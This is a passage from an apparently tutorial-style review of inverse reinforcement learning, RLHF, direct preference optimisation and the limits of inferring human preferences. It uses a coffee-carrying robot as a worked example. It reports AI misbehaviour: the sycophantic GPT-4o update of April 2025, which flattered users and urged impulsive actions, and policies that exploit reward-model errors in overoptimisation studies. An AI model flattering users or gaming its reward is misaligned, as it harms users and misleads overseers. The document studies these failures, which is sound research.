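If the owner takes the long route nine times in ten, the method sets the weights so that the long route is worth 2.2 points more than the short one, because a gap of that size gives the long route a probability of 0.9. Unlike Ng and Russell's method, it can account for the one trip by the short route, and it estimates the strength of the preference from the data. But it produces a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. If the only data is one trip by the long route, an infinite gap makes that data most probable, so without an added constraint the method widens the gap without limit, whereas the Bayesian calculation gives 0.78.

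Scoring whole routes can also give a different result from scoring one action at a time. Suppose the owner has three equally good routes. One goes left, and the other two go right together before splitting. Ramachandran and Amir's formula gives the left route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Rawat and Rust consider the first result biased towards paths with fewer branches. Whether a third is more realistic depends on whether the owner sees the two paths on the right as separate routes.

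In its original form, the method needs a list of all possible states and full knowledge of the transitions between them. It is also biased towards risk when outcomes are uncertain, because it counts randomness in the world as if the person had chosen it. Ziebart and colleagues corrected the bias in 2010 by measuring only the randomness in the person's choices. Planning in every round still takes a lot of computation, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this inner loop as common in IRL. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method, reduces the computation by planning only a little between updates, and replaces hand-written features with a neural network.

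Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) show maximum entropy applied to nearly the same cup problem. A robot arm had to keep a cup upright and avoid passing over electronics, using about 95 features that included distances to objects and whether each object was electronic. With that last feature, a robot that has learned to avoid electronics can also avoid a tablet it has never seen, if it can recognise one, which it couldn't do if it had only learned to avoid one position on the desk.

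The method's reliance on frequency is a problem when several imperfect people give the demonstrations. If nine hurried helpers take the short route and one careful helper takes the long one, the most probable weights favour the short route. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead ask for an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour, and keep every reward consistent with all the limits. Their method outperformed the alternatives tested in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. However, if a limit is set too low because a helper's skill is overestimated, the method can rule out the true reward.

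### Whether inferred rewards transfer

In the mildest test, the system faces new cases in the same world. Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 squares in which 30% of moves failed and a few regions gave a reward. A policy that copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations than their IRL method to approach the expert's performance. Policies that copied the expert's usual action in each region did better at first than square-by-square copying, but never reached the expert's level because one rule per region was too crude. The test favoured IRL because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features and the algorithm had a model of how moves worked.

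Methods for inferring preferences have also been tested on real routes. Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the accuracy on held-out trips was nearly 80%, though this figure depends on how much of the predicted route has to match the actual one. They also describe the largest published application that they know of. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The fitted reward improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

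A harder test is to change how the world responds to actions. Rawat and Rust recount that Fu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a simulated four-legged ant, comparing two adversarial methods. In these methods, a network learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, while the robot learns to make the two harder to tell apart. When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, the ant trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) failed completely, but an ant using the reward from adversarial IRL (AIRL) learned a new crawling gait.

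GAIL failed because its training signal mixed what the expert wanted with how the expert's body worked. A learned reward can have a similar problem in the desk example. Suppose the owner always turns right because the laptop is on the left. A reward fitted closely to those actions may penalise turning left rather than moving over the laptop. If someone then moves the laptop to the right, the robot will maximise its reward by carrying the coffee over the keyboard. Learning a reward therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, because many rewards fit the same behaviour in one setting but lead to different behaviour in another.

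AIRL tries to separate the two parts by giving its discriminating network the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The term $h$ is meant to capture how promising each state is, given how the world works, and $g$ to capture the reward. After training, the robot discards $h$ and plans with $g$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. The second condition allows for a dislike of having the cup above a laptop, but not a dislike of jerky movements, which depends on the action.

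Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network on many examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, then tested whether it could infer unfamiliar goals from new behaviour without a formula, such as Boltzmann's, relating behaviour to rewards. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The researchers evaluated the inferred rewards by planning with them and scoring the results against the hidden true reward, which is the right test of usefulness. However, the method transfers to new goals only if the demonstrators are the same kinds of people, acting in the same kinds of ways, as in training.

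Lee and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Rawat and Rust, used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to infer the preferences of serial fiction readers. They fixed the reward for quitting at zero to separate the pleasure of a chapter from the anticipation of later ones. They then predicted how readers would respond to different prices. Rawat and Rust report no comparison between these predictions and what readers did after a price change, so the study relied on the inferred rewards transferring to new prices but did not test whether they do.

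*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) identifies a case in which plain imitation is enough. If people choose as the maximum-entropy model describes, and the transitions and discount factor stay fixed, the logarithm of a cloned policy's probabilities works as a reward. It gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For the owner who cares about the laptop, the logarithms are −0.05 for the long route and −3.05 for the short one. They differ by 3 points, as do the true rewards of −2 and −5. A robot choosing between routes on the same desk, with the same arm, would gain nothing from searching for the reward separately.

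The exact reward matters again if the robot gets a new arm that moves differently, or has to plan with a different discount factor. The paper's method handles these cases by assuming something about the reward, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. In the paper's experiments, it recovered known rewards more accurately than an earlier method, DeepPQR. That accuracy still depends on the assumption being true, which the robot can't confirm from the owner's movements.

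## Inferring what people want from comparisons and other feedback

Comparisons let people teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but very hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot. Almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which looks more like a backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about 900 of these judgements, collected in less than an hour, to teach the robot to do backflips.

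### The Bradley-Terry model

Most methods that learn from comparisons use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann-rational model with only two options, A and B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. The result is the logistic function of the difference in reward, the same S-shaped curve that Platt scaling uses. The person's reliability, $\beta$, is now part of the scale of the rewards.

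Only the difference between the two options' scores matters, so adding 10 points to both changes nothing. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good.

For a language model, the reward model is a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. Engineers train it to make the recorded choices probable. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

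$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

Suppose the network scores one answer 1.0 and another 0.5, so it predicts that a rater will choose the first 62% of the time. The loss is 0.47 if the rater does so and 0.97 if not. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability the network gave to the answer the rater rejected (0.38 if the rater chose the first, 0.62 if the second). If raters choose the first answer three times in four, these changes cancel out on average when the gap between the scores reaches log 3, or 1.10 points.

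Raters also make mistakes regardless of how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters respond at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of a rater choosing either option between 5% and 95%.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a policy produces behaviour, people compare samples of it, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy learns to get higher scores from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes simultaneously. Their raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and could choose either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them.

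On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the policies improved substantially on most games, but the Qbert policy never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The backflip result is weaker evidence, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and had no true reward to check the result against.

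The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the goal. In Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, and each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model. The policy then practised on 31,000 prompts to maximise

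$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \kappa \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage. (Papers usually write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but $\beta$ already stands for a person's reliability here.) The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards unusual answers that the reward model may misjudge.

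Raters preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training that produces these gains can also worsen calibration, as described earlier.

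### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to learn from the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the derivation, which begins with the policy that maximises the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}.$$

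Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. But rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy,

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Substituting into the earlier loss gives one that depends only on the policy:

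$$-\log\sigma\left(\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the policy's own probabilities imply a reward function.

Under the formulas, both methods can strongly amplify a mild preference. If raters choose one answer three times in four, its reward is 1.10 points higher than the other's. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, when $\kappa = 0.1$, but by only 3 when $\kappa = 1$.

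The two methods share an ideal solution but can differ in practice. RLHF scores new answers as the policy produces them, while the basic version of direct preference optimisation trains only on the recorded pairs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared them in *RewardBench 2* on an 8-billion-parameter model. Direct preference optimisation raised the model's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3, and the best RLHF run scored higher still. However, that run was picked from many with different reward models and settings, which favoured RLHF.

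### Corrections, stop commands, ratings and language

People give many other kinds of feedback, often without meaning to. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind as a choice from a set of options. To interpret it, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would mean for its own movement, which they call grounding. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options and $\psi(c)$ is the movement that option $c$ stands for, then

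$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\bigr)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\bigl(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\bigr)}.$$

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either movement shown | That movement |
| Demonstration | Any movement they could have shown | That movement |
| Correction | Any push on the arm | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
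| Stop command | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Staying still from now on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Any instruction the robot might receive | An average over the movements that fit the instruction |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Suppose the robot is about to carry the coffee over the laptop and the owner presses stop. As before, that route is worth −5 to an owner who cares about the laptop and −1 to one who doesn't. Stopping leaves the coffee undelivered, which is worth, say, −3 to either owner. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who cares presses the button 88% of the time, and one who doesn't care presses it 12% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two equally likely, the press raises the probability that the owner cares from 0.5 to 0.88.

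If different kinds of feedback are independent of each other once the reward is fixed, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. The probability that the owner cares rose to 0.78 after one trip by the long route, and adding the stop command raises it to 0.96. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still combines demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands this way.

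When a robot interprets language, considering what else the person could have said prevents some overly literal readings. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but an owner who wanted that would probably have said "stay still". The formula accounts for this because "stay still" is among the options.

The robot may be wrong about which options the owner had. If the owner doesn't press the button, the same calculation lowers the probability that they care from 0.50 to 0.12. But if the owner was in another room, they couldn't have pressed it, so not pressing it is no evidence about whether they care. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that this risk exists whenever the robot has to guess the set of options.

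Numerical ratings are harder to fit into the scheme. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats all the scores on the scale as the options, but every score refers to the same movement. Under the basic formula they would all be equally likely, so a robot needs a further assumption about how scores depend on rewards. Praise and punishment avoid this problem because people tend to judge a robot against their expectations. A punishment means the movement was worse than expected, and the same movement might earn praise from someone who had expected less.

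### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and training a policy against it tends to exploit its errors. Ordinary noise makes the real gain smaller than it looks. If each score is the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise that is as widely spread as the true reward, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers gives only half the apparent improvement. Systematic errors can do more damage. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, raising the score further may make the answers worse.

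Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since asking people about every answer would cost too much, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for them. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

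$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training set. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the whole gain has disappeared at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, limited the damage from over-optimisation. At a given KL divergence, it raised the score from the trained reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score.

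Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model but is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted this family of methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of the answers are relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

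$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. Even someone who knew exactly how good those were could do no better than pick the best one. If 1% of answers are relevant, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations and a million allow 4.5, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by little more than a third. Moving the policy further than the data supports brings no benefit in this model, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$.

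They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation and fitted better than growth proportional to $M$ or its square root. However, a gold model is more consistent than a crowd of people and can't show which mistakes human raters would make.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

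On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal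 from the update, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

The tests before launch also missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias in those ratings would have made the update look better in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

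More ratings of the same kind would not have solved this, because the ratings differed from what OpenAI wanted. A person rating one reply may also see too little of its effects to judge it.

### When raters disagree

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. If raters disagree, the score reflects how often they prefer each answer, so it doesn't distinguish a divided population from one in which everyone is nearly indifferent.

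Suppose seven users in ten prefer answers with jokes by 2 points, and the other three dislike them by 10 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the larger group choose the joking answer 88% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never. Overall, the joking answer wins 62% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about half a point higher. Yet the average user is 1.6 points worse off with the jokes. The strong feelings of the minority barely count, because a person can't choose an answer more than once however much they care. (This average assumes that a point means the same to everyone, which comparisons can't establish.)

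Training then makes the result more one-sided. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a policy that initially joked half the time would joke about 99% of the time if training reached its optimum. A reward model that also received information about the user could score the same answer differently for each group.

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors, who had passed a screening test, were guessing what the people who wrote the prompts wanted. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not been screened and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did.

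Disagreement between raters also limits how accurate a reward model can be. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, the best predictor of a single rater's choice is right between 73% and 84% of the time. The lower figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one applies if the level of disagreement is the same on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. The models may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

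### How well reward models predict people and policies

*RewardBench 2* uses 1,865 prompts to test how well reward models spot faulty answers. In most of its six categories, a reward model must give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best of more than 100 models scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

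Malik and colleagues chose to test accuracy instead of agreement with human preferences, which they consider partly subjective, so these scores do not show how well a reward model predicts people's tastes. Ouyang and colleagues' figures of about 70% do measure agreement with individual raters, but they date from 2022 and come from pairs of answers, where guessing would score 50%. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that most reward models produce a single score with no estimate of its uncertainty, so their output usually does not show when a prediction is doubtful.

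How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts a policy's quality depends on how engineers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

The link was much weaker when 17 reward models were used to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Mismatches between the reward model and the policy mattered more. When the two came from different base models or had trained on different kinds of prompts, the policy did much worse, and some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve it.

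Earlier studies had found similar problems. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported that reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and that accuracy was a better predictor of results when the reward model was used to pick the best answer than when it was used for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy.

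One reason is that a benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones and favours any that the reward model overrates. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Dividing every score by 100 would not affect accuracy, but with the same $\kappa$, training would hardly change the policy.

Tests that target particular faults may predict those faults better. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes hard cases in which the better answer has the less attractive style, and policies trained with reward models that did well on these cases were less biased towards style. Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on the policy's own base model, because the high-scoring model itself may not suit the policy.

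## What human behaviour cannot reveal about preferences

More data improves an estimate of someone's preferences only if different preferences would produce different data. Some reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation could not show which of them is correct. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would distinguish it from all others, and behaviour alone is rarely enough to do this.

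### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, turns one reward function into another without changing the best behaviour. It assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds the difference between neighbouring states to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the reward for a step can depend on the state $s'$ where the step ends. Over a whole movement, each state's number enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the first term:

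$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state.

Suppose carrying the cup takes two steps. The owner's reward is −5 for moving it over the laptop, −2 for moving it around, and 0 for the last step to the far side of the desk. The discount factor is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 10 above the laptop and 0 everywhere else. The new reward gives 4 points for moving the cup over the laptop (−5 + 0.9 × 10) and takes away 10 for moving it off. The total for that route is 4 − 0.9 × 10, which is still −5. An owner with the new reward would act just like the real one, even though the new reward seems to describe someone who likes having the cup above the laptop.

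Chance adds more ambiguity, because only an action's average reward affects behaviour. Suppose a fast carry spills coffee on the keyboard one time in ten. A reward of −50 for a spill and 0 for a clean carry averages −5. So does a reward of +40 for a spill and −10 for a clean carry. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) use the term "redistribution" for changing the rewards of individual outcomes while keeping the average the same. They prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

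Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what the robot uses the reward for.

| Use of the learned reward | Shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the same arm and discount factor | No effect | No effect |
| Planning from a new starting position | No effect | No effect |
| Planning with a different discount factor | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Planning with an arm that moves differently | No effect, if the reward depends on where each step ends | Can change the choice |
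| Scoring a short clip of a movement | Can change the score | Can change the score |
| Explaining what the owner values | Misleading | Misleading |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the route that passes over the laptop is worth 4 − 5 = −1 under the shaped reward, so the robot prefers it to the long route, which is worth −2. An arm that spills half the time would earn an average of 15 points per fast carry under the redistributed reward, while the real owner would lose 25. A clip that stops with the cup above the laptop scores 4 under the shaped reward and −5 under the owner's.

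Economists estimate rewards to predict how people will respond to policy changes, which is one of the uses in which the ambiguity does harm. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish households' preferences about cars in order to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars. Denmark had long had very high car taxes with little variation, so the researchers could not look up how people had behaved under low taxes.

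### Separating goals from competence

Shaping leaves the reward function ambiguous, but the robot can still infer which route its owner prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the robot can't infer even this from behaviour without assumptions about the owner's competence. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone can't rule out any reward function.

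An owner who always carries the cup around the laptop fits all of these descriptions:

| What the owner wants | How the owner pursues it |
|---|---|
| To keep coffee away from the laptop | Competently |
| To get coffee onto the laptop | By always choosing the worst option for that goal |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these movements | Perfectly, one step at a time |

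A robot that can't rule out any reward function has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the goal and the planner. Any explanation has to reproduce the owner's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit explanation is only slightly longer than that, since it just has to run that program and ignore the goal. This holds even if the shortest program for the behaviour contains the owner's real goals and biases,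 because the habit explanation can include that whole program as the habit.

The explanation with the opposite goal needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the true one. Under the standard version of this rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the minus signs add 5 bits, the shorter explanation is favoured 32 to 1, and nothing guarantees that the shorter one is true. Observation will never change those odds, as the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, because the two explanations make identical predictions. This matters for a robot because it acts on the goal it infers, whereas in physics either theory would predict equally well.

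Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture assumes that explanations are written in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on this conjecture.

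### What could rule out the wrong explanations

Watching the owner in several environments makes their preferences less ambiguous. Someone who gained 40 points from a spill would use the fast carry more often with an arm that spilled half the time, and someone who lost 50 would use it less. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing optimal behaviour under every possible kind of movement would settle questions like this. But an owner who wants coffee on the laptop and always chooses the worst way to get it there will behave like the careful owner in every environment.

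A robot that infers preferences from behaviour needs an assumption about how people pursue their goals. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out someone who consistently acts against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge one another's goals and errors, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Their theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences is therefore compatible with successful inference, provided that some of the information comes from outside the behaviour.

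To learn from several imperfect demonstrators, Kim and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that each person performs no worse than a given limit. A tight limit also excludes the self-defeating owner. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators can greatly narrow the possible rewards even if none of them is close to optimal, provided their behaviour covers enough different situations. But a reward that values everything equally satisfies every limit, so the method needs another rule to exclude it. The limits must also come from someone who already knows how competent the demonstrators are.

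Even with data on human errors, inferring preferences requires assumptions. The network that Schwarzer and colleagues trained, for example, learns from behaviour paired with known rewards, and someone has to supply those rewards. If researchers ask a volunteer to put a block on a red square, they will probably assume that the volunteer wants it there, which is reasonable in a laboratory but is still a normative assumption.

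### How wrong a model of people can be

A model can exclude absurd explanations and still be wrong about people. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when a robot has unlimited data. They asked separately whether the inferred reward identifies the best policies and whether it ranks all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated for the best policies | Errors tolerated for the full ranking |
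|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people take the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but hard to describe simply | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The second row is encouraging for many uses because the robot will still find the best policy when an owner's mistakes follow a strange pattern, as long as the best action in each situation is also the owner's most common one. This condition fails if an owner prefers the long route on reflection but takes the short one 60% of the time because they are usually in a hurry.

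The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ applies to unlimited data, not to the one or two demonstrations in the earlier calculations, and it requires the true $\beta$ to be the same in every situation. For the maximum-entropy model, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise allows the weight to vary with the reward function but tolerates no other kind of error.

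None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error of either kind can make the inferred reward substantially wrong. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that the reward would stay roughly right. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards will be below 0.5.

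For example, suppose the cup's owner has a discount factor of 0.9, but the robot assumes 0.89. Under that assumption, a reward of −895 for moving the cup over the laptop and +1,000 for moving it off fits the owner's behaviour perfectly. At 0.89, the route over the laptop is worth −895 + 890 = −5, as it should be. At the owner's real discount factor, it is worth −895 + 900 = +5, so it looks better than the long route.

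This worst case arises only when large gains and losses almost cancel, and a learning method that favours small rewards would not choose such an answer. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. People do sometimes have large gains and losses that nearly cancel, such as when they borrow money to spend now and repay later.

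The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can produce the largest possible error in the reward. Suppose two owners barely care which route the robot takes, but one prefers the long route by 0.01 points and the other prefers the short one by 0.01. With $\beta = 1$, the first takes the long route 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their rankings are opposite, so the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. If a robot confused the two, either owner would lose only 0.01 points per trip. The distance doesn't measure how strong a preference is, so a large distance doesn't always mean that the person would mind the error much.

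### Acting when several rewards remain possible

If the evidence leaves several rewards possible, the robot can choose an action that would be acceptable under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the possible ones and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the option whose worst loss is smallest:

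$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the evidence and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

Suppose the robot has narrowed its owner down to two types. As before, the long route is worth −2 to both. The short route is worth −5 if the owner cares about the laptop and −1 if not. Taking the short route could lose 3 points compared with the best choice, while taking the long one could lose only 1. The robot can do slightly better by taking the short route at random one time in four, which makes its average loss 0.75 points whichever type the owner is.

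Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for a given use. If a loss of 0.75 points is too large, no policy can guarantee an acceptable result without more evidence. The figure depends on the use as well as the evidence. A robot that only has to match the performance of a policy it already knows on the same desk can copy that policy and lose nothing, whatever the reward.

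The rule ignores probabilities, so it would give the same answer even if 99% of owners didn't care about the laptop, in which case the short route would be better on average. It also relies on the set containing the true reward. But a set that includes every reward brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which every policy has a terrible worst case. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only one family of uses, judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, and they tested it only in a small illustrative experiment.

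### People who are still learning

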